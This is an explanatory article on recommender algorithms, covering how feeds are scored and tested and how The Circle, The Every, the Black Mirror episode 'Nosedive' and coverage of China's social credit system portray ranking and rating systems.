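# Recommender algorithms as characters in film, television and fiction

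## How a feed is ranked and what it means to make it a character

A recommender algorithm, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a service such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. The resulting stream of posts or videos is the person's feed. Many social networks began by showing the newest posts first. Twitter and Instagram switched to ranked feeds in 2016, and most large platforms now rank. During the same years, novelists, screenwriters and documentary makers began putting these systems into stories. Ranking software has no face or voice, and an audience cannot watch it work, so each of these storytellers had to find something to represent it. People disagree about whether these representations explain the software or misdescribe it, and the answer depends on what the software does.

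### From billions of posts to one screen

A large platform may hold billions of items, but a phone shows only one or two at a time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process of choosing them into four stages. First, moderation filters remove posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a quick, rough selection of posts the user might care about. A slower program scores these candidates and ranks them by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance so that one account does not fill the screen.

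X has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow a real feed through these steps. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version that the company released in 2025. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates 15 probabilities, such as how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost it. The software turns those estimates into a score, sorts the posts, filters them again and adds advertisements.

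Engagement means measurable responses such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Engineers train the model on records of past engagement and judge it by how accurately it predicts future engagement. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) summarizes the method as predicting a user's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity here depends mostly on past behavior. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, whose expertise helps with app design, but he finds that the ranking itself relies on patterns the model finds in these records, with very little human insight about what holds people's attention.

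Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, which is low for an app that people sometimes say reads minds. Predictions this loose about one person and one post can still be accurate across millions of people, and he attributes both the power and the danger of recommenders to this aggregate accuracy.

### The score

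The step from probabilities to a ranking is arithmetic. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, compared what companies, journalists and leaked documents had revealed about the major platforms and found the same core in all of them:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

A weight is a number that sets how much one kind of response counts. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15, and has two posts to rank for a user. The model predicts that the user will like post A with probability 0.20 and comment on it with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.05 for a like and 0.04 for a comment.

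Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35

Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65

Post B ranks first, even though fewer people would like it. If a thousand similar users saw each post, A would get about 200 likes and 10 comments, and B about 50 likes and 40 comments. The formula doesn't account for why people comment, so B could be a good question about baking bread or an insult to half the country.

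The weight of 15 settles the contest, and somebody at the company chose it. With a comment weight of 5 the two posts would tie at 0.25, and with anything lower A would lead, although the model's predictions would be the same throughout. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the line in the same place. Prediction is "a forecasting task", they write, while the weighting is "a judgment made by the platform". Some companies let software search for the best weights, but even then people pick the goal of the search, such as the number of users who come back. (Real platforms have often weighted comments or replies far above likes.)

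Working formulas have many more terms, some of which lower an item's score. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) reproduces an illustrative formula that gives a predicted share a weight of 10 and probable clickbait a weight of minus 10. Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Still, engagement is the core of the calculation, and the negative terms are corrections to it.

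Users and creators also shape the feed. Users click, linger and reply, and creators notice what spreads and make more of it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which engineers train the algorithm on data about people's behavior, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see changes how they behave. Small differences grow as the loop repeats. Narayanan suggests that if one of a creator's two posts is 10% more engaging than the other, it may end up with a hundred times the reach. He therefore thinks the algorithm and its users make a feed ugly together, and he distrusts the usual explanations that the algorithm rewards negativity or that people are simply negative. In his view, researchers are not close to being able to untangle the loops fully.

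### Tests, proxies and Goodhart's law

Companies test changes to a feed with A/B tests. A company gives one randomly chosen group of users the changed feed, leaves a control group with the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference in their behavior suggests that the change caused it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms run such tests routinely and that outside researchers have only restricted access to the results.

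Experiments that inform a launch typically last one to two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Recent tests at Instagram were about as long. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) tested six terms of the feed's scoring formula on live users for twelve to seventeen days and judged each term by the criteria for launching it, which for two of them included time spent in the feed.

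A two-week test can give the wrong answer about a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks, people were spending 0.5% less time watching, but by three months they were watching more than the group without the change. A company that trusted the early figure would have dropped a change that eventually increased viewing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size.

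Narayanan considers collective harms impossible to measure with A/B tests, even in principle, because the comparison works only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a feed spreads a false rumor about an election, for example, the control group gets the same government as the people who saw the rumor.

A company cannot observe whether a given video was good for a given person, so its tests rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Engagement is a practical proxy because it can be measured for every post in every feed. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call it an often effective guide to what people want, but add that it can reward material that is misleading, outrageous or addictive. Brown describes what engagement misses in terms of desires about desires. A person may want the next video and also wish not to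 want it, but a record of views shows only the first desire.

Proxy optimization means pushing a proxy as high as possible, and the usual warning against it is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails that drew clicks whatever the video contained. The company then switched to watch time, which was harder to increase with a thumbnail alone. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer run more users came back.

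In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is enormous. In a feed, suppose the engagement a post draws equals its value to the user plus an error. If the errors are always modest, the posts with the highest engagement will mostly be valuable, but if a few worthless posts have huge errors because hardly anyone can scroll past them, they will fill the top of the list, which is all a user sees. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimizing the measure merely stops helping the goal, and strong when it does damage.

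Which case describes real feeds seems to depend on the subject. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, though this was not true everywhere. Several had found the relationship stronger for political and health content. Participants also found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings users back more often than a chronological feed does, which is why companies keep doing it.

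An engineer raises a ranking weight, a two-week test comes out well, creators adapt, and users reply to whatever annoys them. The result can be diffuse harm, which many people, rules and systems produce together without any one person intending it. Lerman calls the mismatch "functional, not intended" because the software performs as its makers designed it to.

### Giving the calculation a face

Personification presents something that is not a person as a character with thoughts, wishes and speech. Painters have personified Death and Justice for centuries. Personification goes further than a phrase such as "the algorithm decided", which describes software as acting but gives it no face or motive. It also goes further than what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which is predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

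Audiences may need little encouragement to supply the motive themselves. Narayanan writes that when online advertisements show earwax or toenail fungus, it is easy to picture evil advertisers cackling at the disgust of millions. The likelier cause is a system that optimizes click rate. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the click rate does not reflect the disgust of the viewers who leave the page.

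Critics of personified recommenders claim that a character misrepresents the diffuse pursuit of a proxy measure. Defenders claim that the public could not have grasped the harm without a character.

The two claims apply most directly to stories that cast the algorithm as a person. *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a documentary with acted scenes, does this with three men at a control panel. Such a story presents the predicting and scoring, which no human being does post by post, as the work of someone who wants something. The real score is a weighted sum, which has no wishes, though it is hard to see how a camera could film a weighted sum.

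Storytellers can dramatize such a system in three other ways, none of which requires the software to speak. One is to have no villain. In "Nosedive" (2016), an episode of *Black Mirror*, people rate one another after every encounter and live by the resulting scores. The episode has a rating scheme instead of a feed, but it comes closest of the four to showing diffuse harm, because ordinary users do the damage through small acts that each seem reasonable. The drawback is that the story leaves out whoever set up the scheme and chose what it would reward.

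Another way is to show a founder who has lost control, like the head of a social media company in "Smithereens" (2019), also from *Black Mirror*. Narayanan's essay partly supports this portrayal, since he thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommenders. But they still control the weights and the goal, and a story about a helpless founder can obscure that.

The remaining approach, and the earliest in this group of works, is to make the company the villain, as Dave Eggers did in his novel *The Circle* (2013). The software stays in the background, and the story focuses on the people who set its goals. This is in one respect the least fanciful choice, because such people exist and do meet to choose targets. But fiction tends to show a company's leaders deliberately causing harm that a real company failed to measure, or measured and tolerated.

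## The Circle and The Every: the company as villain, 2013 to 2021

Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, published in October 2013, follows Mae Holland, a young woman who takes a customer service job at the Circle, a California technology company that has absorbed Google, Facebook and Twitter. The company owes its success to TruYou, a system that gives each person one verified account for everything they do online. Three men run the company. Ty Gospodinov, a reclusive programmer, invented TruYou. Tom Stenton, the chief executive, makes the money and deals with the company's enemies. Eamon Bailey, the genial public face, preaches that everyone should be able to see everything. Software constantly measures people in the book, though it never speaks or schemes, and much of what goes wrong for Mae begins with one of these measurements.

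### Mae's numbers

Customers rate Mae's answers, and she aims for 99% or better on each of several hundred inquiries a day. Software also ranks her against her colleagues by her social activity on the company's internal network. In this Participation Rank, or PartiRank, a lower number is better.

HTMLGiant's *25 Points* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Mae spends an evening trying to improve her rank. In an hour she sends 4 zings (short public posts), 32 comments and 88 "smiles" (similar to likes), and reaches 7,288. By 8 o'clock she has posted in 11 discussion groups, signed up for 67 more feeds and climbed to 6,872. By 10:16, after answering about 70 messages and signing nine petitions, she is at 5,342. Other people then repost her seventh zing about a new company service 2,904 times, and she jumps to 3,887.

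PartiRank illustrates Goodhart's law. It is supposed to measure how much an employee belongs to the community, but once Mae works to raise it, it mostly measures how many buttons she has pressed. The passage leaves out what the nine petitions are for. One lucky post also moves her 1,455 places. This resembles real platforms, where, as Narayanan suggests, a small difference in appeal can become a huge difference in reach.

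PartiRank is not a recommender, however, because it scores people rather than posts. Mae's own feed seems to be unranked, since she works her way through a backlog of a few hundred posts. This is understandable, because Twitter and Instagram did not rank their feeds yet either. Eggers therefore dramatizes the pressure to produce engagement but writes very little about software choosing what people see.

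Another score, the Conversion Rate, tracks how often Mae's recommendations lead other people to buy things. It is the novel's clearest link between her sociability and the company's income. Mae gets more screens on her desk as the company finds new ways to monitor its staff, and at one point she has seven. Kirkus Reviews (2013) found the growing number of screens comical.

The damage to Mae is gradual. Margaret Atwood, reviewing *The Circle* in The New York Review of Books in November 2013, noticed that Mae is anxious most of the time in a supposed utopia, measures approval in messages and smiles, and is terrified of being cast out. In *Demoxie* (2020), an article on the novel's politics, Maurer and Rostbøll point to the attacks she has a few times a week, in which she feels a black tear opening inside her. The reviewer for CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, compared her conversations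 to a telemarketer's script and observed that she can talk frankly with her friend Annie only in the bathroom. The company chose to rank its staff and presses them to take part. Together with her colleagues' expectations and her own ambition, this makes Mae anxious and insincere, though none of the founders sets out to do so.

### The founders' project

It is clearer who causes the larger harms in the plot. SeeChange is a small, cheap wireless camera that people can plant anywhere, and Bailey presents it as a way to prevent crime and abuse. According to The Auburn Plainsman's *Dave Eggers* (2017), Eggers wrestled with this idea while writing the dialogue, asking how anyone could oppose a watchful eye that prevents crime. He concluded that constant tracking and free will are mutually exclusive.

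One night Mae borrows a kayak from a closed rental shop, and SeeChange cameras on the waterfront record her. She expects Bailey to fire her. Instead he questions her in a scripted public confession until she arrives at three slogans: "Secrets are lies", "Sharing is caring" and "Privacy is theft". The slogans appear on a screen behind them, and *A Little Bit Beta* (The Millions, 2013) pointed out that Eggers lays them out on the page exactly as George Orwell did the slogans in *1984*. Mae then agrees to "go transparent" by wearing a camera all day and broadcasting what it records.

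The Circle's leaders bring about this outcome deliberately, rather than through a ranking formula, though the metrics help them. Bailey seems sincere in wanting it. His son has cerebral palsy and experiences much of the world through other people's videos, so Bailey thinks that not recording a kayak trip deprives the boy of something. Stenton wants power. Politicians who oppose the Circle fall one after another, others agree to wear cameras, and the company moves toward making a Circle account compulsory for voting. Once Mae is transparent, she has an audience to please, and she gives up junk food and white lies without anyone telling her to.

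Mercer, Mae's former boyfriend, gives the novel's best account of harm that nobody plans. When he warns her about the company's growing control, she asks whether he imagines them all in a room planning world domination. He says no, they are all people like her, and that is the scary part: "Individually you don't know what you're doing collectively."

Mae demonstrates SoulSearch, a program that enlists the company's users and their cameras to find people. It locates a fugitive criminal within minutes, to cheers, and she then uses it on Mercer, who has gone into hiding to escape the Circle. Drones carrying messages of friendship chase his truck until he drives off a bridge and dies. Bailey responds that this would not have happened in a self-driving car. Maurer and Rostbøll treat the hunt as a kind of instant vote, in which an excited crowd acts together with no time to cool down. The founders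 supplied the program and the stage, Mae chose the target, and a very large number of strangers joined in, though hardly any of them can have wanted him dead.

### Two endings

Late in the novel Mae learns that Kalden, a mysterious colleague she has been sleeping with, is Ty. He is horrified by how the others have used his invention and asks her to help him stop it by reading her viewers a statement of digital rights. It declares that not every human activity can be measured and condemns the endless collection of data to put a value on whatever people do. She pretends to agree, then reports him to Bailey and Stenton, who silence him. The book ends with Mae at the hospital bed of Annie, who broke down and fell into a coma after a company program published shameful facts about her ancestors. Mae looks at her and wonders when the Circle will be able to read thoughts.

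One of the three villains repents, and it makes no difference. The employee who saves the company is under no threat and expects no obvious reward, but acts because she believes in it. In this version, removing Bailey and Stenton might not help much either, because they have taught thousands of people to want what they want.

James Ponsoldt directed the 2017 film and wrote it with Eggers. Emma Watson plays Mae and Tom Hanks plays Bailey. Several changes from the novel make Mae more sympathetic. The cameras save her life when her kayak capsizes, which gives her a better reason to convert. In the film the crowd calls for Mercer, and Bailey talks a reluctant Mae into the search. At the end she invites Bailey and Stenton on stage to go transparent like her, and announces that Ty has found all their email accounts and made them public. Somebody cuts the power, and the audience lights her with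 their phones.

In the film, the problem appears to be two hypocritical executives who exempted themselves from their own rule, and the solution is to expose them, even though exposure is what the company sells. In the last scene Mae is kayaking again and doesn't mind the drones overhead. The executives have lost but the surveillance continues, which could be deliberate irony or confused storytelling. Audiences polled at the time gave the film a D+.

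### What Eggers knew, and what reviewers thought he got wrong

Eggers deliberately did unusually little research for the novel. In *A Brief Q&A with Dave Eggers About The Circle*, on the website of McSweeney's, the publishing house he founded, he said that he had never visited Google, Facebook, Twitter or any other internet campus. He also didn't interview their employees or read books about them, because he wanted the novel to have no real-life counterparts. But he had lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for most of twenty years. He would invent something a little creepy and then read about the real thing the next day. The reviewer at Digital Trends, a technology site, found it almost impossible to believe that Eggers had no actual company in mind. Kate Losse, a former Facebook employee, accused him of copying her memoir *The Boy Kings*, which he said he had not read.

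Other technology writers complained that the book was too far removed from the companies they knew. *Wired* dismissed it as "what the internet looks like if you don't understand it". Boing Boing (2013) quoted Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic*, who thought middle schoolers had a more nuanced understanding of online openness than Eggers's characters. His main evidence was that almost nobody watched livestreams, so he argued that millions of people would never follow a corporate spokeswoman around a campus.

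That objection was out of date by the time the film came out, when Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all offered live video to ordinary users. The Ringer's *The Circle Is a Crude Warning* (2017) is largely a retraction by a technology journalist who had scoffed at the novel in 2013. Wade Roush's *Dave Eggers's "The Circle" Fails as Satire, Succeeds as Prophecy* (2014) had already made a similar distinction between the novel's satire and its predictions. Roush had covered Silicon Valley for four years and thought its leaders far more self-aware and less ruthless than the Wise Men. He wrote that a company that couldn't get people to use Google+ was not about to take over from the police and Congress. But he conceded that the cameras were plausible, because Google's subsidiary Nest had just bought Dropcam, which made small wireless cameras much like SeeChange.

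The gadgets held up better than the motives, which are the weakest part of the company-as-villain approach. The Ringer's writer recalled that in 2013 she had seen real executives as hubristic people who bumble into crises, whereas Eggers wrote them as cartoonish plotters. By 2017, the behavior of executives at companies such as Uber, where employees built systems to sabotage regulators, had made his villains look less absurd. She still thought he credited them with a malice and competence that did not exist in Silicon Valley. A reviewer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the Circle has no privacy office. Real companies have staff whose job is to object, and a plot about how their objections get overruled would probably be more realistic, though slower.

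Hillary Kelly made the most damaging version of the complaint in The New Republic's *Dave Eggers's Overwrought Paranoia* (2013). Eggers's monster, she wrote, is a lumbering Godzilla that anyone can see for miles, while real invasions of privacy are small, creeping pinpricks. This is hard to answer as a criticism of Bailey and Stenton, but it is less fair to the chapters at Mae's desk, which consist almost entirely of pinpricks. Annie tells Mae that the company will hammer her with thousands of tiny nails and that she will love it. HTMLGiant's reviewer found the human characters flat but read the long lists of zings and rankings with a "breathless, click-through-again compulsiveness", as though online late at night.

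Atwood defended the flatness by placing the book in the tradition of Menippean satire, which treats moral defects as perversions of the intellect more than as flaws of character. She read the Wise Men as emblems, like the three harpooners in *Moby-Dick*, who represent ideas for the reader to think through. She thought one of the novel's purposes was to show that good intentions can lead people astray more blindly than bad ones. This makes Bailey a better villain than Stenton, who has "flat, unreadable" eyes and keeps a shark. Bailey sincerely pursues a measurable ideal past the point of sense, and so has something in common with a company pursuing engagement.

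Roush offered a more practical defense, arguing that even a flimsy novel can make a social point more memorably than an essay. He found this novel more invigorating than recent nonfiction by Jaron Lanier and Evgeny Morozov on the same themes. His verdict is weak evidence that the public needs a character to understand the harm, since he is only one reader and a professional one.

### The Every, and whether users are to blame

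Eggers returned to the company in *The Every* (2021). The Circle has bought an online retailer that closely resembles Amazon and renamed itself the Every, and Mae is now its chief executive. Delaney Wells, a former forest ranger, takes a job there to destroy it. She plans to propose products so intolerable that the public will turn against the company.

Delaney and her friend Wes begin with an app that judges whether your friends are being truthful. People love it, so she suggests one that tells you whether you enjoyed the food you just ate. Another rates your orgasms and compares them with your neighbors'. Both are also hits. In Corinne Segal's 2021 interview, *Dave Eggers on Writing About the Absurdities of Mass Surveillance*, Eggers said that the book began with the question of whether any idea is bad enough to make users say "enough", and that "the answer is, of course, no."

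*The Every* seems to shift the blame from the company to the public. In *The Circle*, Bailey has to talk people into transparency, but the public in *The Every* already wants to be measured. Eggers told Segal that the change that had struck him most since 2013 was people's growing discomfort with uncertainty and subjectivity. He mentioned a joke in the novel about art students who refuse to let professors grade them and ask for an algorithm instead. People who used to make judgments no longer want the responsibility, he said, and the people they judge don't trust them anyway. The interviewer for Alta Journal also thought the book focuses less on technology than on the need that produces the apps.

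However, Delaney's scheme is a poor test of who is responsible. She treats an app's popularity as users' judgment of it, which is the same mistake a company makes when it treats engagement as a measure of value. Brown's point about viewing records also applies to apps, since an app's uptake shows that people want it but not whether they wish they didn't. Users also don't choose independently. If all your friends run the truthfulness app, refusing to use it looks like admitting that you lie. And because the Every is a near-monopoly, a customer who has had enough has few alternatives.

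The company also has its own intentions. In Publishers Weekly's *A Bigger Big Brother* (2021), Eggers said its leaders think they can perfect humanity through a closed ecosystem and round-the-clock surveillance, and consider themselves uniquely qualified to do it. He told Segal that in the book the company even uses environmental efforts to gather power. The resistance movement Delaney discovers inside the Every is a trap. On a hike with Delaney, Mae turns off all tracking and pushes her off a cliff.

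In *The Every*, Eggers blames the users as well as management, since the chief executive murders a critic herself. His account is more complete than the one in *The Circle*, because the company and its customers now encourage each other, much as a recommender and its users do in the loop that Lerman describes. But the murder then shifts the blame back toward a single culprit. Chelsea Leu, reviewing the book for the *New York Times*, objected instead that it left her too little room to reach her own conclusions.

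Eggers's working methods help to explain why both novels keep returning to people. For the sequel he read some books on the ethics of technology, including Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but again avoided books about how the companies work. He told Segal that most people in the industry spend 80 to 90% of their day on a screen, which is hard to dramatize, so he reversed the proportion and wrote mainly about encounters away from screens, which left less room for ranking software.

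On the way up to the cliff, Delaney pitches her most extreme idea: combining everything the Every privately measures about a person into one public score of that person's total worth. The Black Mirror episode "Nosedive" had shown a similar public score five years earlier, but it has no equivalent of Mae Holland, the Every's chief executive.

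## "Nosedive": a rating system without a villain, 2016

In "Nosedive", people already live with the kind of single public score of a person's worth that Delaney proposes in *The Every*. Netflix released the episode on October 21, 2016, as the first of the third season of *Black Mirror*, a British anthology series that Charlie Brooker created in 2011. The characters rate each other from one to five stars on their phones after every encounter, even with a stranger on the street. Eye implants show them anyone's average at a glance, and landlords, employers and airlines base decisions on it.

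Lacie Pound, played by Bryce Dallas Howard, is an office worker with a score of 4.2. By the end she is in jail with a score below one. Nobody has plotted against her, and most of the people she met did nothing worse than give her a low rating on their phones.

### Lacie's fall

Lacie's lease is running out, and she wants an apartment in a luxury development called Pelican Cove, which offers a discount to tenants rated 4.5 or higher. She is already as pleasant as she can manage, and her score has stopped rising. A consultant advises her to win over highly rated people, because their ratings carry more weight. She posts a photograph of Mr. Rags, a doll she made as a child with her friend Naomi, who is now a 4.8. Naomi gives it five stars and asks Lacie to be her maid of honor and speak to hundreds of guests rated 4.7 or above. Lacie commits to the apartment, counting on their ratings.

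On the day Lacie travels, several mishaps lower her rating to 4.183. The airline cancels her flight, and a seat on another requires a rating of at least 4.2. She makes a scene, so security staff take a point off her score for 24 hours and put her on "double damage", which doubles the effect of low ratings. She can now rent only an old car. It runs out of power on the road, and she cannot recharge it. While she is hitchhiking, Naomi tells her not to come, because a guest with such a low score would hurt Naomi's own. Lacie sneaks into the wedding anyway, seizes the microphone, insults the bride and threatens to behead Mr. Rags with a knife. Many guests give her low ratings, which still count double.

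Most of these rules resemble accepted practices. Landlords look for reliable tenants, airlines favor some customers over others, and airports punish people who shout at the staff. The trouble comes from tying them all to one number. Lacie loses the seat because her score is low, and her angry reaction lowers it again. By the next day, when the airport penalty would have expired, she is in a cell.

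The people around Lacie also have reasons to make things worse. At her office, Chester hands out smoothies to win back colleagues who took his ex-partner's side in a breakup, but his score keeps falling until he can't get into the building. Colleagues risk their own ratings by being kind to him. Naomi may not dislike Lacie, but inviting her to the wedding carries the same risk.

### A worked example

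The episode doesn't give a formula for the score, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a woman has 100 past ratings that average 4.2, each with a weight of 1. She then annoys a highly rated stranger, who gives her one star with a weight of 10.

New score = (100 × 4.2 + 10 × 1) / (100 + 10) = 430 / 110, or about 3.9

With a weight of 1, the same bad rating would have left her at about 4.17. The extra weight makes the loss serious, but the score could still recover. Suppose that in a normal week she receives ten ratings of weight 1 that average 3.4, and one five-star rating of weight 10 from a highly rated friend. These average (34 + 50) / 20 = 4.2, which is why her score had been steady. Ten more such weeks would bring her back to about 4.1.

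If the friend then avoids being seen with anyone below 4.0, the five-star ratings stop and only the ten ordinary ratings arrive each week. After ten weeks she is at about 3.7 and heading for 3.4. Apart from the one stranger, nobody has rated her more harshly than before. Her score is falling because the friend who used to give her five stars now avoids her.

One departure can also cause others. In this example, her score falls below 3.8 in the fourth week, and any acquaintances who use that score as their cutoff will leave too. If they were the ones who gave her fours, the average of the remaining ratings also drops. The friend's caution then looks wise, although it helped cause the fall it was meant to avoid.

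### Why nobody stops it

Several people and businesses in the episode benefit from the ratings. Pelican Cove attracts desirable tenants, and the consultants sell advice. Highly rated people are treated better and their votes count for more, so the people with the most influence over everyone's score have the least reason to complain.

A landlord or an airline could ignore the scores, and whoever runs the scheme, whom the episode never shows, could reduce the weights or abolish double damage. The public could also stop rating, but only together, because anyone who stops alone suffers the consequences alone. Economists call this a collective action problem. Susan, the truck driver who picks Lacie up, fell from 4.6 to 1.4 after she stopped caring about ratings. She stopped because her husband, who had cancer, was passed over for treatment when his score was too low. She feels freer, but that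 doesn't make it safe for Lacie to do the same.

Rashida Jones and Michael Schur wrote the script from Brooker's outline. In Time's *Rashida Jones and Mike Schur's Black Mirror Episode Will Make You Rethink*, Jones said the characters can either join the system or live off the grid: "There's no opting out." She added that the story reminded her that she herself still had a choice, though it sometimes didn't feel that way.

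Researchers have since reproduced diffuse harm like Lacie's in simulated social networks with no ranking algorithm. The episode is less useful as a picture of a recommender, because Lacie's score is one number that everybody sees and it records judgments that people made on purpose, whereas a feed differs from user to user and rests mostly on predictions. Naomi sees the photograph of Mr. Rags, for example, but the plot never depends on why that post reached her. The nearest real equivalent to the score is probably Uber's system, in which drivers and passengers rate each other. Lacie's rating system and a feed do both use weights that somebody had to choose.

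### From a schemer to a people-pleaser

Brooker first imagined the story as a film comedy about a high-status person who has 24 hours to lower his ranking. In his later outline, the main character was playing the ratings system and traveling to an important work presentation. Jones and Schur made her someone who badly needs people to like her, and changed the presentation to a wedding. In an early draft, her speech went viral and made her famous. In the finished version, she and a man in the opposite cell, both free of ratings, shout insults at each other with growing delight.

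These changes removed the closest thing the story had to a schemer. Slate's *Black Mirror's Stars and Writers on How They Made the Most Disturbing Season Yet* (2016) identified the villain as a culture in which Lacie's worth depends on pleasing others. Jones connected this with Sheryl Sandberg's idea that women learn to be liked while men learn to be powerful. Brooker told the magazine that technology "doesn't tend to be the villain" in his stories, and compared it to a new limb that people haven't learned to control. But he also blamed the design of social media for rewarding extreme opinions, a tendency he called "baked into the system". Most ratings in the episode are also extreme, either ones or fives.

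Schur put more of the responsibility on users. He told Time he didn't think social media turned anybody evil, but he thought people with good or evil tendencies would find tools to magnify them. Jones was less sure which came first, and called the relationship between Twitter and its users a "symbiotic dance". Both positions fit the episode, where the ratings exploit a wish to be liked that Lacie would have had without them.

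A 2014 episode of the sitcom *Community* had already used the idea. *Trying Too Hard* (2016) recalled in its review of "Nosedive" that people rated four or five in that episode rule and exile those rated one. Brooker said he hadn't known about the episode. During pre-production he saw advertising for Peeple, a real app for rating people, and at first thought it was promoting a comedy show. Critics mostly liked "Nosedive", especially Howard's performance and the sickly pastel look that the director, Joe Wright, gave it, though several found the plot predictable. At the Toronto festival screening, Schur heard what he called recognition laughter from people who saw their own habits in Lacie's.

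### How "Nosedive" came to mean China

Within weeks, journalists were comparing the episode to China. In 2014 the Chinese government had published a six-year plan for a "social credit system", which was meant to increase trust in a country with serious problems of fraud and unsafe food. Fortune (2016) reported in November that the authorities would score each citizen, and likened this to the episode. The show's Facebook page shared a newspaper article about the Chinese plans the same month. By 2018 the comparison was so common that Jefferson (2018), in *No, China isn't Black Mirror*, collected several nearly identical headlines about the episode coming true.

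Chinese courts keep a public blacklist of people who fail to obey judgments against them, and people on it cannot buy plane tickets. Fortune (2019) gave official figures of more than 17 million blocked flights and 5 million blocked high-speed train trips by the end of 2018, and found the resemblance to Lacie's story a bit too close.

But star ratings hadn't put those people on the list. Jefferson describes a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, who couldn't buy a plane ticket in 2016 because a court had ordered him to apologize and officials judged his apology insincere, reportedly in part because he had sent it on April Fools' Day. Lacie misses her flight because she has irritated a series of strangers, but Li's dispute was with a court, and being more polite to strangers would not have helped him. Jefferson concluded that the threat in China came from state and corporate power, whereas in "Nosedive" it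 comes from the crowd.

### What the specialists found

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese regulations, had been correcting press reports about social credit for years. In *Untrustworthy*, he divides social credit into three parts with different aims: reports on whether borrowers repay loans, blacklists for breaking laws and regulations, and moral education about honesty. China's 2014 plan for social credit doesn't mention a score for citizens, and neither does any other high-level legal document on the subject that he knows of. The blacklists mostly draw on records the government already had. A company blacklisted for selling tainted food may have trouble getting a license in another industry, and its managers can't simply start again under a new name.

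Some local governments did score residents. Daum said in a 2018 China Law & Policy interview, *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?*, that he had found no real consequences of a bad score, except perhaps shame, and that a good score might get your lawn mowed for free. The best-known scheme, in the small city of Rongcheng, started each resident at 1,000 points, deducted points for traffic violations and added points for volunteering. According to Jefferson, a low score there could make it harder to get a government job, a more serious consequence than Daum described. Unlike the characters in "Nosedive", though, residents couldn't take points from a neighbor for being rude.

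Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the China research institute MERICS, wrote in 2022 that most of this had faded. His *China's social credit score* calls the system fragmented, barely digitized and mainly concerned with businesses. The local pilots were criticized inside China too, and in 2019 the central authorities ruled that the pilots could not use scores to penalize citizens. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programs that few people use. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* adds that in some places volunteers, not AI, had done the scoring. German journalists who visited Rongcheng in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

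The court blacklist is still a serious matter. It listed about nine million people when The China Story's article appeared. By then, the courts had blacklisted some companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan and banned their executives from flying. Daum and Brussee argue that the imaginary score distracts from real abuses, such as the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang and laws that punish speech.

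Two Chinese examples come closer to the episode. Sesame Credit, a voluntary private score launched in 2015 by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, based 5% of a user's score on their friends' scores, which gave users a small reason to choose friends as Naomi does. China's central bank refused it an official license in 2017. The other example is a rule for online chat groups, which Daum discussed in extracts published as China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018). It required the companies that host such groups to give each user a credit level and adjust their service to match. Companies faced real consequences for letting rule-breakers stay but risked little by cutting off an innocent user. Daum considered this the nearest the system came to everybody rating everybody. The state created the pressure to shun people, but the companies would have acted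 for much the same reason as Lacie's friends, to protect themselves.

New central guidelines for China's social credit system in 2025 still contained no comprehensive social score, Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reported, but they gave citizens no better protection from state control either. A study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, again found a patchwork of schemes and only a limited number of cities that rate residents, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). Lin warns that combining AI with detailed profiles of citizens could still turn these ratings into a tool for monitoring behavior. In *China, Where Even the Rubbish Bins Watch You* (2026), an article for the Ukrainian channel 2+2, Yevheniia Nesterenko repeats the myth that one system assesses every citizen around the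 clock.

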